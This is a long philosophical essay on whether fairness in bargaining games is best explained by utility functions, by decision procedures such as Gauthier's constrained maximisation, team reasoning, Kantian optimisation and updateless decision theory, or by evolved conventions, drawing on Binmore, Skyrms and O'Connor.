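In most laboratory games the players arrive as equals and the experimenter assigns their roles at random, so Fehr and Schmidt take equality as the standard of fairness. Ann and Bob did not arrive as equals, since each claims to have done most of the work on their joint project. But the model is easy to adapt. Suppose Ann's utility is her own money minus α for each unit by which she falls short of 60% of what they actually receive together. This leaves out any discomfort she might feel at getting too much.

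If Bob offers her 40 of the 100 units, she falls 20 short, so accepting is worth 40 − 20α. If she refuses, they receive nothing, and 60% of nothing is nothing, so she has no shortfall and her utility is 0. She accepts for certain if α is below 2 and refuses for certain if it is above 2. More generally, the lowest offer she takes is 60α/(1 + α), which is 30 units when α is 1 and 48 when it is 4. (These values of α are not on Fehr and Schmidt's scale, because they count the gap between the players, which is twice the shortfall from an equal share.)

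The two-part scheme can now account for the 60. Ann's principle that shares should match effort goes into her utility function, and her estimate that she did 60% of the work goes into her beliefs. If her α is 2 and she learns that she did only half, the lowest offer she will accept falls from 40 to about 33.

The adapted model does not produce the random response described in the previous section, in which Ann accepts 40 with a probability of two-thirds. Unless α is exactly 2, one of her options is better and she should always take it. If α is exactly 2, she could randomize, but she would have no reason to prefer those odds to any others.

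Bob might nevertheless face the same odds. If he does not know Ann's α and thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is below 2, then offering 40 earns him two-thirds of 60, or 40, on average, which is what he would get by offering her 60. His uncertainty about her α therefore deters him as much as her random rule would. But his beliefs only happen to produce these odds, which the random rule is designed to produce. If he came to think the chance of a low α was greater than two-thirds, offering 40 would again earn him more than offering 60.

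The model also bears on Dacyn's observation that Ann prefers an average of 40/40 to a division of 40/60. Under 40/60, her utility is 40 − 20α. Under Dacyn's lottery, she has a 40% chance of her own division, worth 60, and a 40% chance of Bob's, worth 40 − 20α, so her expected utility is 40 − 8α. She therefore prefers the lottery for any positive α, for reasons unrelated to discouraging inflated claims.

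But now let her compare the lottery with splitting the profit evenly. An even split is worth 50 − 10α to her. We can write the two values as

- even split: 10(5 − α);
- lottery: 8(5 − α).

If α is below 5, the even split is better than the lottery, and if α is above 5, both are worse than no deal, so no value of α makes the lottery her favourite. This utility function can explain why she would rather have 40/40 than 40/60, but not why she would accept a one-in-five chance of losing the whole profit when an even split is available. A defender of the view has to say that Ann accepts this risk for tactical reasons, because she expects that splitting the difference would lead Bob, or later partners, to exaggerate. To justify this as a best response, the defender has to describe a larger game in which people choose their claims after learning how she bargains.

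### Two replies to Dacyn

The commenter on *Conceptual problems with utility functions* who wanted to add fairness to the utility function also questioned Dacyn's diagnosis. According to this commenter, the ultimatum game is hard because each player's strategy depends on the other's, with no obvious way to end the regress, and this difficulty has nothing to do with utility functions. The commenter also said that perfectly selfish agents would never add fairness for its own sake, and would at most approximate it so that their offers were not rejected.

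Dacyn replied that the regress is optional. A player can "literally just do something", and real people do. It seems silly to call them irrational when the supposedly rational action comes from a calculation that never finishes. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a player must complete the regress before acting. But habit could let people stop just as well as a value could.

In July 2018 a reviewer who summarised the post for an AI alignment newsletter made the stronger claim that in any formally defined game where an agent has perfect information, including about the other agents, its utility function determines what it should do. The answer may conflict with our intuitions, as it does in the ultimatum game. The reviewer thought adding more values was the wrong remedy, because the problem was the formal game, which always leaves out important features of the real world. In a repeated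 ultimatum game, for example, the reviewer expected fairness to arise naturally.

Whether this answers Dacyn depends on what "perfect information about the other agents" covers. If Ann knows what Bob will do, her utilities determine her best response (apart from ties). But she may know only what he wants and that he is rational. That is usually enough in Fehr and Schmidt's ultimatum game, where Bob moves first and can work out which offers she will accept, but not in the demand game.

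Fairness in the utilities does help there. If Ann and Bob both have Fehr and Schmidt's α of 1, neither will take less than a third of the money. The number of whole-unit equilibria that share out all 100 units falls from 101 to 33, from 34/66 to 66/34. If both have an α of 4, only 11 are left, from 45/55 to 55/45. That is a big improvement on pure selfishness, but Ann and Bob still have to choose among the remaining equilibria. They can also fail to agree in new ways. When α is 1 and both demand 67 or more, neither will give way, because each would rather have nothing than the 33 or less that the other's demand leaves.

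### Commitment and preference

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, raises a different difficulty: people sometimes act on values that their preferences do not contain. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that he distinguishes between narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment as motives. Sympathy means that other people's situation affects your own well-being. Commitment means choosing something you expect to leave you worse off than another available choice.

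Sen gives the example of torture, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012). If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, you have sympathy for them. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Sen argues that commitment separates what a person chooses from her own welfare, and that much of economic theory assumes the two go together.

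The same distinction applies to two responders who refuse a 90/10 offer. One would feel so bad about Bob's 90 that her 10 would not be worth having. Fehr and Schmidt's formula describes her well, since she suffers from having less than Bob. The other would enjoy the 10 and hardly think about Bob's 90, but she refuses because she believes that nobody should agree to such a division. A formula for her welfare would wrongly predict that she accepts.

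If a utility function represents a person's welfare, as in the view Sen attacks, only the first responder's concern for fairness belongs in it. The second responder's has to go into her decision procedure or some third part of her. Yet her concern is as intrinsic as the first responder's, since she isn't trying to get better offers. So the line between utility function and decision procedure would divide intrinsic concerns for fairness. Her procedure would also fail the test of neutrality, because it would contain a view about who should get what.

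Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, replies by changing the definition of preference. He rejects two definitions that he finds in Sen, one in terms of expected advantage and the other in terms of choice, and defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation. You prefer refusing to accepting if you rank it higher after taking into account everything you consider relevant, including your commitments. The second responder therefore acts on her preferences when she refuses, even though accepting would be better for her.

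This view uses the all-things-considered reading of utility from the first section. Hausman's version has an answer to the worry that this reading reduces utility to a summary of choices. In *Constraints and Counterpreferential Choice* (Hausman 2012), preferences are among the causes of a choice and combine with beliefs to determine it, so an analyst can ask about them separately. For example, a responder who accepts 10 because she misread it as 50 has not shown that she likes low offers.

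On Hausman's definition, all intrinsic fairness goes into the utility function, whether it takes the form of a feeling or a principle. The decision procedure can then be neutral about who should get what. But this makes "fairness belongs in the utility function" true largely by definition, and the ranking no longer shows which considerations went into it. Thoma (2024), in *Reply to Hausman*, contends that the best explanations of behaviour will often cite partial evaluations instead of total ones. For example, we learn more about Ann's refusal from the partial evaluation "Ann thinks her work deserved more" than from the fact that she ranks refusing over accepting. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) goes further and argues that economics doesn't need the kind of explicit definition of preference that Hausman wants. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends his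 account against both criticisms.

Hausman's definition has difficulty with the money-minded responder from the first section, whose policy is to refuse anything below 40. Suppose Bob offers her 10 anyway, and she will never bargain again. If her total evaluation includes her commitment to the rule, she prefers to refuse, and a purely tactical rule has entered her utility function. Her utilities would then change whenever she changed her decision procedure, so the two would fail the test of independence. If her evaluation leaves the rule out, she chooses against her preference by refusing, which the definition was meant to avoid. A defender of the view can reply that a rational responder who wants only money would take the 10, but this assumes that she ought to choose act by act, which people who favour policies deny.

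## The view that fairness belongs in the decision procedure

The money-minded responder who refuses anything below 40 is hard to describe if all fairness has to go into the utility function. It is easier to keep her preferences as they are and change only her reasoning, so that she still wants money but doesn't simply ask which of her options pays most now. Philosophers and economists have proposed several other questions she might ask. If selfish people who ask one of these questions reach fair divisions, we can explain those divisions without assuming a taste for fairness.

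### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends morality as a rational constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest in situations where everybody ends up worse off if each person directly maximises her own utility. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual example. In the version in Binmore's *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), each player chooses "dove" or "hawk". Two doves get 2 each and two hawks get 1 each. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 0.

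A "straightforward maximiser" always plays hawk, which gives her a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A "constrained maximiser" plays dove if she expects the other player to do the same, and hawk otherwise. Both have the same utilities, but two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get 2 each, while two straightforward maximisers get 1 each.

Everything depends on recognition. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Suppose a fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and play dove with probability p, and otherwise both play hawk. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, she mistakes him for her own kind with probability q, and he takes advantage of her. The average payoffs are

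- constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q;
- straightforward: 1 + 2rq.

The constrained maximisers do better if p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r. If they make up half the population, they must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled, and if they make up a tenth, more than eleven times. The required ratio never falls below two, even when nearly everyone is constrained. Colleagues of many years may recognise each other this reliably, but between anonymous strangers in a laboratory p and q would be about equal, so constrained maximisers would not do better.

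Gauthier extends the idea to unfair bargains. His agent joins only schemes that come close to being fair, and rejects others even when they beat having no agreement, because a person known to accept anything will get poor terms. This disposition can lead her to refuse a 90/10 split even if she wants only money.

She still needs to know which schemes are fair. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that Gauthier's claim about rational dispositions comes with a distinctive view of which arrangements are fair. Roughly, the bargainers should each give up the same proportion of the most they could have gained. If Ann and Bob could earn nothing without each other, this gives 50/50. If Ann could have made 20 of the 100 units alone and Bob nothing, it gives 60/40, because each could have gained at most 80 from working together and each gains 40.

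So Gauthier's principle can give Ann her 60, but it does so because of what she could earn without Bob, not because she worked harder. Gauthier thinks self-interested bargainers would arrive at this principle. If he is right, it adds no independent view about who deserves what, and the procedure stays neutral. But Nash also began with self-interested bargainers and reached a different rule, which agrees with Gauthier's in this example but not in general. Someone who doubts Gauthier's derivation will think his agent's decision procedure contains a view of fair shares.

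### Binmore's objection

The economist Ken Binmore thinks that Gauthier has misdescribed the game. In his view, rational players do not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because it lacks the conditions for rational cooperation, and he sees no paradox in this. In *Playing Fair* (1994), he argues that people who can read each other's dispositions are playing a different game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann's choice has no effect on Bob's. But if Bob can see her disposition and respond to it, her choice of disposition affects what he does, and a correct description of the game has to include this effect.

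In that game, Ann and Bob each choose to be constrained or straightforward, and each can see what the other has chosen. Two constrained players get 2 each, and players in any other pairing get 1 each. A straightforward maximiser would choose to become constrained, since she would never get less and would sometimes get more. Ordinary reasoning with ordinary utilities is therefore enough to explain why she would want to be constrained.

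The difficulty comes when Ann has to act on her disposition, because once Bob has committed himself to dove, playing hawk would bring her 3 instead of 2. If she can still play hawk, Bob has not seen what she will do, and if she can't, she has no choice left to reason about. Gauthier answered that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests this answer with two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. By Gauthier's principle it would be rational for the second to ignore the threat, even though he knows that both of them will die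 if he does. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view.

In the 1990s, Gauthier held roughly that a person should carry out a plan only if she will do at least as well as she would have done without it. This revised view is much less useful for explaining refusals. Suppose our responder adopts her threshold of 40 and Bob offers 10 anyway. Refusing would leave her with nothing, whereas without the threshold she would have had at least 1, so she should take the 10. The revised view can support keeping a fair agreement that has already benefited both sides, but not refusing an unfair offer after the threat of refusal has failed.

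Binmore (2006) also doubts that people's dispositions are easy enough to read. In *Why do people cooperate?*, he calls the contrary belief the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and traces it back through Gauthier to Darwin, who considered and rejected it. He cites as evidence against it the many successful deceptions reported in any newspaper. A hawk who can pass for a constrained maximiser gets 3 from each person he fools, so people have a strong incentive to learn to fake the disposition. Constrained maximisation can therefore stop being advantageous as deceivers improve, even if nobody's reasoning has become worse, though this doesn't prove that q is always too high for Gauthier's argument.

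### Team reasoning

A simpler game makes a better case for changing the reasoning, because nobody in it has any motive to deceive. In Hi-Lo, Ann and Bob each choose High or Low without communicating:

| | Bob chooses High | Bob chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses High | 2 each | 0 each |
| Ann chooses Low | 0 each | 1 each |

Standard theory does not imply that Ann and Bob should both choose High, though it seems obvious that they should. High is better for Ann only if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that Bob will choose it, and Bob's best choice depends on her in the same way. Both choosing High is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing Low. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, treats this as a general problem. When people only partly control the outcome, an instruction to maximise expected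 utility is incomplete without assumptions about what the others will do.

Making Ann and Bob care about each other doesn't help either. They always get equal amounts, so a dislike of inequality changes nothing. If each of them instead values the group's total payoff, which is 4 when both choose High, 2 when both choose Low and 0 otherwise, Low is still the best reply to Low.

Michael Bacharach therefore credited the choice of High to a different kind of reasoning. In *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), which Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden edited after his death, he distinguishes changing what the players want from changing who they take to be acting. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what he will do?" Gold and Sugden later set out the reasoning as an explicit argument, which runs roughly as follows for Ann:

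1. Bob and I form a group, and we both think of ourselves that way.
2. We both want the group to do as well as it can.
3. Both choosing High is the one combination that is best for the group.
4. So each of us should choose High.

Ann doesn't first have to predict Bob's choice and then respond to it. She works out the best combination and does her part.

The prisoner's dilemma would be a worse test of this idea than Hi-Lo, where a concern for the total doesn't explain the players' choice as well as team reasoning does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a team reasoner plays dove because two doves produce the largest total. But a player whose utility function values the total for its own sake will also play dove, whatever she expects the other to do, so that utility function explains her choice just as well.

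But ordinary reasoning can explain the choice of High if we add the right beliefs. If Ann has no idea what Bob will do, she might treat his choice as a coin toss. She then gives him a one-half chance of choosing High, which is more than the one-third she needs to choose it herself. If Bob expects her to reason this way, he chooses High too. Bacharach's followers can object that this explanation starts with Ann treating Bob as less thoughtful than herself, when both know that both are rational. The objection is fair against a theory of ideal agents but weaker against a theory of real people, who may well think this way. Hi-Lo therefore shows clearly that caring more about others isn't enough, but it is less clear that the players need a new form of reasoning.

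Team reasoning also has trouble in the demand game. All 101 divisions of the money give the group the same total of 100, so step 3 fails because no single combination is best. Ann and Bob can rule out demands that waste money or clash, but they still have to choose between 50/50 and 60/40. If the group ranks equal divisions above unequal ones, 50/50 comes out best. The view then partly succeeds, because the individual utility functions can stay selfish, but fairness is still in the ranking of outcomes, as part of the group's utility function. Partners who each think they deserve 60 will also disagree about how the group should rank the divisions.

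### Kantian optimisation

The economist John Roemer gives a procedure that does pick out an equal division in the demand game. He complains that behavioural economists have kept the usual best-response reasoning and added exotic preferences to explain why people cooperate. In his theory, from *How We Cooperate* (2019), people can have ordinary self-interested preferences but use a different procedure for acting on them. In a game where the players are in the same position, each chooses the action she would most like everyone to choose. Roemer calls this Kantian optimisation, after Kant's principle that you should act only on a maxim you could will as a universal law.

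In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann gets 2 if both players choose dove and 1 if both choose hawk, so she plays dove. In Hi-Lo she chooses High. In the demand game she considers what she would get if she and Bob both demanded the same amount d. She would get d if d is at most 50 and nothing if it is more, so she demands 50, and so does Bob. They reach an even split without any taste for equality or any prediction about each other, which is the best result so far for the view that fairness belongs in the decision procedure.

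The even split depends on both players having to make the same demand. Roemer's more general version covers cases in which people do different amounts. Each player asks whether she would like everybody to multiply their action by the same factor, and the players are in a Kantian equilibrium when nobody would. Suppose Ann demands 70 and Bob 30. If both raise their demands by a tenth, the total is 110 and they get nothing. If both lower them by a tenth, they get 63 and 27, which is worse for each. So 70/30 is a Kantian equilibrium, and by the same argument, so is every other division of the full 100. The test excludes demands of 30/50, which both would like to scale up, and 60/60, which both would like to scale down. It therefore rules out waste but doesn't determine how the players should divide the 100.

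The ultimatum game gives a similar result. Suppose a coin toss decides who proposes, and each player chooses a policy for both roles. If everyone offers x and accepts x, Ann gets 100 − x half the time and x the other half, an average of 50 for any x. A Kantian who cares only about her average payoff has no reason to prefer offering 50 to offering 1. She will prefer 50 if she dislikes risk, because it gives her the same amount whichever way the coin lands. Her fair offer would then come from her attitude to risk, which is already part of her utility function.

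In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) objects to the Kantian question. He recalls that when his mother asked him as a child to suppose that everybody behaved as he did, he would silently answer that he was not everybody. Suppose Ann is almost certain that Bob will demand 60. If he does, she gets nothing by demanding 50 on the grounds that it would work well if both did so, but she gets 40 by demanding 40. Roemer can reply that people reason in the Kantian way only when they trust enough others to do the same. But Ann then needs a belief about Bob before she knows which protocol to use.

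Experiments also suggest that people do not always use the same protocol. According to Binmore, slightly more than half of subjects cooperate when they first play the prisoner's dilemma. Two independent surveys of experiments in which people decide how much to contribute to a common good found that 90% end up contributing nothing. Roemer could say that these subjects had lost their trust in one another, but a procedure that people drop after a few rounds still does poorly on the test of stability.

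### What counts as doing the same thing

The joint project, in which Ann and Bob each claim 60, raises a harder problem for Kantian reasoning. Ann asks what would happen if they both did what she is about to do, but she can describe her action in several ways:

| Rule that both follow | Result |
|---|---|
| Demand 50 | 50 each |
| Demand what you think you deserve | 60 + 60, so nothing |
| Demand your share of the recorded hours | the full 100, divided by hours |

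The first rule succeeds and the second fails, though a sincere person could express the same principle of rewarding work as either the second rule or the third. If the records show that Ann did 60% of the work, the third rule gives her 60 and Bob 40. The instruction to choose what you would want everyone to do doesn't determine whether "the same thing" means the same number of units or the same pay per hour. If they choose by self-interest and Ann has worked longer, she prefers the hourly rule and Bob prefers the equal one.

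Roemer can answer that his simple protocol applies only to players in the same position, and that Ann and Bob are not. But we have to decide which differences between them matter before we can say this. They may differ in hours, skill or need, and treating any of these as irrelevant is already part of a view about fair shares. A theorist who describes the strategies as plain numbers in effect ignores all of them. That is reasonable for two strangers who find 100 units on the street, but for the joint project it excludes Ann's claim without considering her argument for it.

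Ann can adopt the Kantian procedure without changing what she wants, so it passes the test of independence. But its neutrality depends on a description that somebody has to supply. An economist could also build the Kantian question into Ann's preferences, so her behaviour alone may not show whether her procedure or her utility function is unusual.

### Refusing low offers by policy

Policy-choosing theories don't need such a description of "the same action". Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory in 2017. Both are logical decision theories.

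An updateless agent compares policies by how well they do on average over all the situations she thought possible at the start. She doesn't drop a situation from the average when she learns that she isn't in it. Suppose she has adopted the threshold of 40 from the first section, because enough proposers can predict her for it to raise her average earnings, and an offer of 10 arrives. She can infer that this proposer did not predict her. Refusing will cost her 10 and will not change his mind. She refuses anyway, because the same policy would have earned her 40 from a proposer who predicted her.

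Functional decision theory treats her choice as the output of a calculation that Bob can also run. If he is a perfect predictor, he would have offered 40 instead of 10 had the output been "refuse". On this reasoning, she does not give up 10 units by refusing.

Neither agent values fairness. If a machine chose the offers by drawing cards, both would accept 1 unit, because a policy of refusing low offers could not improve the next card. A responder with the dislike of inequality that Fehr and Schmidt model would still refuse a small enough share from the machine if another person got the rest. Policy choice is therefore a clear example of how tactical fairness can belong in the decision procedure.

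The procedure is worse at explaining why the threshold should be fair. Yudkowsky's rule takes the fair share as given, and someone choosing a policy only for money would have no reason to set the threshold at the fair share. Choosing by policy also leaves the disagreement over Parfit's island unresolved. Defenders of this approach think the man should ignore the threat if ignoring threats was the best policy, while critics think that a policy's past advantages give him no reason to die for a coconut.

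### Values or decision theory?

The 2010 LessWrong post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* asks which part of a person should get the credit for such conduct. In its main example, a variant of Parfit's hitchhiker, you are dying in the desert. Omega, which predicts people perfectly, will rescue you only if it predicts that you will pay it one cent afterwards. Paying brings you no further benefit once you are safe, but everyone who wakes up in hospital pays, because Omega rescues only people who will.

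The post offers two explanations of why a survivor pays. Either she values Omega having the cent more than keeping it herself, or she values only her own benefit but has a decision theory that could get her through the desert. Both explanations rely on the fact that only payers survive. The post argues for the second because the first also needs an assumption about her values.

The post then gives the same two explanations for parents and for prisoners who will not betray their accomplices. Parents may value their children's welfare, or they may value only their own welfare but be limited to decision theories that survived natural selection. The post suggests that what feels like "the right thing to do" may be how such a decision theory feels from the inside. It does not claim that parents don't really care. On this view, the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma can be accurate, and the players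 cooperate because of how they decide.

The first commenter wanted to put all of this back into the utility function. On this view, evolution gave people an ordinary decision theory, a dislike of breaking promises and faces that make them bad liars. The hitchhiker promises to pay, an ordinary driver sees that she probably means it, and she pays because breaking her word would feel worse than losing the money. This account needs neither a perfect predictor nor a new decision theory. But it doesn't cover the post's own example, in which the hitchhiker and Omega never communicate, so there is no promise to break. The commenter would need another value to explain that case, perhaps gratitude, as well as love to explain the parents' case and loyalty to explain the prisoners'.

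The post's single explanation covers all of these cases, but it gives little indication of which decision theories would survive. Selection also favours hitchhikers who can fool the driver and keep the money, which is the same worry Binmore raises about readable dispositions. The argument from simplicity also proves too much. People who did not eat left no descendants, so we could equally say that nobody values food and that people are merely limited to decision theories that make them eat. Removing every value that natural selection favours would leave very little in the utility function.

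The paired theories that the post calls observationally equivalent are so only within each example. Suppose Omega drops a cent in the street and will never find out who picked it up. Someone who values Omega having the cent more than having it herself will return it, but someone who pays only because payers get rescued has no reason to. Similarly, suppose a responder can refuse 10 units in secret, so that the proposer loses his 90 without learning why, and no one could have predicted the refusal. A responder who dislikes unequal shares will still refuse, while one with a well-designed policy will take the money. But evolution may have produced something much cruder, such as a habit of refusing small shares whenever a person offers them, and a responder with that habit would also refuse in secret.

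## The view that fairness is a convention for choosing among equilibria

In a second post, Dacyn complains that the framework of utility functions and game theory equates resistance to exploitation with maximisation. One commenter replied that this is true only of the framework favoured by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. In ordinary game theory, games with several players are a separate subject, and nobody expects to solve them by working out how a single player would maximise utility. The commenter thought Dacyn's post sounded like an acceptance of ordinary game theory. Dacyn answered that this was fair enough, but did not yet know enough about frameworks other than MIRI's to judge.

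If the commenter is right, it was a mistake to expect the players' utilities to pick out one division. But people do settle on one. One explanation is that they follow a convention, a pattern of behaviour that each person keeps to because she expects the others to. A French driver who moves to Britain starts driving on the left, though neither her wishes nor her reasoning has changed. Similarly, suppose Ann moves from a town where business partners always split their profits evenly to one where the older partner always takes 60%. If she is the younger partner, she used to demand 50% and now demands 40%. In both towns she wants money and makes the best reply to what she expects her partner to demand. On this view, fairness lies in the expectations that people in each town share, not in Ann's utility function or decision procedure.

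This does more than move fairness into Ann's beliefs, which her decision procedure already takes as an input. Her belief that Bob will demand 50 is true only because Bob has a matching belief about her, so we can't explain why the number is 50 by examining Ann alone.

### Focal points and Binmore's theory

The economist Thomas Schelling showed how people who have never dealt with one another can coordinate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These are focal points, options that stand out to each person and that each expects to stand out to the other. An even split stands out in much the same way among the 101 divisions of 100 units, so even a player who doesn't care about equality can use it to coordinate.

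However, which split stands out depends on how people see the problem. Two strangers who find 100 units on the street will notice 50/50, while two partners with a timesheet in front of them may notice 60/40.

*Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006), which summarises Binmore's book *Natural Justice*, offers a theory of where the shared sense of a fair division comes from. He begins with repeated games. Suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, with no known last round. Two doves get 2 each and two hawks get 1 each. If Ann and Bob care enough about the future, both can play dove every time, because each knows that cheating would end the arrangement. But they could also settle into a pattern in which Ann plays hawk every third round and Bob always plays dove. She then averages 7/3 a round and he averages 4/3. Bob accepts this because he would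 get only 1 a round if cooperation broke down.

According to the folk theorem, any average outcome that both players prefer to not cooperating can be an equilibrium of an indefinitely repeated game. Repetition therefore explains why selfish people cooperate, but not on what terms. Binmore thinks fairness evolved to settle the terms. Our ancestors had no courts to enforce a fair deal, so the norm had to be one that nobody could gain by breaking. He dismisses the idea of a natural duty of justice as wishful thinking.

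The norm he arrives at shares gains in proportion to each person's worth:

(x_A − s_A)/w_A = (x_B − s_B)/w_B.

Here x is what a person gets from the agreement, s is what she gets without one, and w is the weight her society gives her. If Ann and Bob get nothing without an agreement and their utilities equal their money, a weight of 3 for Ann and 2 for Bob gives a 60/40 split. The weights may reflect effort, need, merit or rank. Binmore gives the example of a poor relation at an eighteenth-century dinner table, who had better not take a large helping of his favourite dish.

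He also expects the weights to shift over time until the fair division is the one that Nash's theory of bargaining predicts. The weights would then measure bargaining strength, even if people said they measured worth. Suppose Bob's utility is his money, but Ann's is the square root of hers because she is more afraid of ending up with nothing. Nash's rule gives her the amount a that maximises √a × (100 − a), which is about 33. If Binmore is right, their society would eventually regard a third as Ann's fair share, because her caution makes her a weaker bargainer.

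Binmore treats only part of fairness as convention. He thinks the welfare of close relatives is part of our utility functions for biological reasons, and that the method of weighing one person's gains against another's is also innate. Only the weights we give to strangers are a matter of convention. His theory therefore places fairness partly in the utility function, partly in the decision procedure and partly in convention.

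### How equal division spreads

In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms asks what would happen if bargainers did no reasoning. Members of a large population meet at random and play the demand game, each with a fixed demand. Demands that earn more become more common, either because successful people have more children or because others imitate them.

A demand that becomes common has to do well against itself. If everyone demands 60, everyone gets nothing, and a newcomer who demands 30 does better. If everyone demands 30, a newcomer can do better by demanding slightly more. But if everyone demands 50, any newcomer who demands a different amount does worse. (A population in which everyone demands 100 is also in equilibrium, but a few modest players who sometimes met each other would soon out-earn the rest.)

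The population may instead end up with a mixture of demands. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, examine a version of Skyrms's model in which people can demand a third, a half or two-thirds. Each demand earns the following amounts:

| Demand | Partner demands 1/3 | Partner demands 1/2 | Partner demands 2/3 | Average if half the population demands 1/3 and half 2/3 |
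|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

In a population split evenly between modest and greedy players, both types earn a third on average. Someone who demands a half earns only a quarter, because she gets nothing from the greedy half of the population. Her strategy therefore can't spread, although everyone would earn a half if they all demanded it. Half-demanders do better than modest players only when fewer than a third of the population are greedy.

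*Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) measured how often populations fall into such traps by simulating the division of ten dimes 100,000 times from random starting points. The population reached equal division in 62,209 runs. In another 27,469, it ended with some players demanding four dimes and others six, and most of the remaining runs ended in more unequal mixtures. Equal division was the most common result, but a model that produces it in only 62% of runs is a weak explanation of something that nearly everybody does.

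The economist H. Peyton Young added occasional mistakes and experiments to models of this kind. He showed that as these become rarer, the share of time that the population spends at equal division approaches 100%. But the population can take a very long time to get there. In the mixture of fours and sixes, a third of the players demand six, and demanding five yields more than demanding four only if fewer than a fifth do. Alexander and Skyrms calculate that for that to happen in a population of 10,000, 1,334 players would have to switch from six to five at the same time.

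Neighbours make a much bigger difference. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each bargained with the eight people around her and copied the most successful of them. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about sixteen generations on average. When players had the same number of partners but drew them at random, it took over in only about 70%. A player who demands six dimes at the edge of a group of players who demand half has three neighbours he can't deal with, so he earns at most 30 dimes from the other five. Even then, the players opposite him who demand half earn 35, so he copies them.

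Interacting with neighbours helps because it makes players more likely to meet others who make the same demand. Suppose a fifth of everyone's meetings are with their own kind and the rest are random. Greedy players now meet each other more often and get nothing when they do, so the trap shifts to five modest players for every three greedy ones, with both types still earning a third on average. A newcomer who demands a half earns 0.35, which is enough for that demand to spread. D'Arms and colleagues confirm that this much correlation practically eliminates the trap, but they question whether Skyrms is entitled to assume it. A greedy player does best by seeking out modest ones, which would make greedy players less likely to meet each other.

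None of these simulated players wants equality or reasons about it, so equal division can spread without that desire or reasoning. D'Arms and colleagues also doubt that a tendency to demand half amounts to a concept of justice. Evolution might have produced the same behaviour by giving people a liking for equal shares, and the model would be the same.

### Conventions that favour one group

The pressure towards equality depends on everyone being interchangeable. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, explains what happens when people belong to visible groups. Suppose greens and yellows divide 10 units by each demanding 3, 5 or 7, and can vary their demand according to the other person's colour. The groups differ only in their colours, which are arbitrary.

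Without colours, a population can avoid waste only if everyone demands 5. With colours, yellows can demand 7 from greens while greens demand 3 from yellows. Every meeting between the groups then uses all 10 units, so this is as efficient as equal division. A green who demands 5 from a yellow gets nothing instead of 3, so no green can do better by acting alone. Greens may still share equally with one another.

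O'Connor describes an early model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young, in which players remember how past partners behaved and choose the demand that would have done best against them. Two groups of these players most often reached equal division, but they also regularly reached each of the unequal conventions. The players start with equal power, unlike many real groups, and O'Connor acknowledges that models of free bargaining leave out the coercion in the history of racial domination.

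This is awkward for anyone who says that fairness is the convention. A green who demands 3 may think the arrangement unfair, even though she knows the convention and follows it because she would otherwise get nothing. Her complaint must rest on something other than the convention. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, does not claim otherwise. He says that evolutionary analysis does not tell us what to do, and that existing social contracts are "not altogether admirable".

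Defenders of the convention view can reply that she learned her standard from another convention, equal sharing among greens. She may well have, but that convention does not cover yellows, and she has extended it to them herself. The view therefore explains what she demands better than it explains what she thinks she should get.

### When two conventions meet

Ann and Bob's joint project presents a different difficulty. Suppose partners share profits by hours worked where Ann comes from, and by the value of each partner's contribution where Bob comes from. Ann's convention would give her 60, and Bob's would give him 60. If each follows the convention that worked at home, they both get nothing.

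In *A taste for fairness*, Bicchieri (2005) gives evidence that the same facts can support conflicting claims. In some experiments, proposers earned their position by scoring higher on a quiz. Many of them thought this entitled them to more than half, but responders did not share their view. Bicchieri thinks people in one culture usually agree on which reasons justify an unequal share, such as merit or need, but disagree about how much weight to give each.

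One reply is that societies also have conventions for settling such disputes, such as going to an arbitrator or splitting the difference. But Ann and Bob may not share such a convention either, and splitting the difference rewards inflated claims. A second reply is that people may follow general rules, which can cover cases they have never met. Bruner (2018), in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, models such rules and finds a privileged place for the utilitarian one, which maximises the sum of the two players' utilities. Binmore's theory leads to proportional gains instead, so it isn't clear which general rule we should expect people to share.

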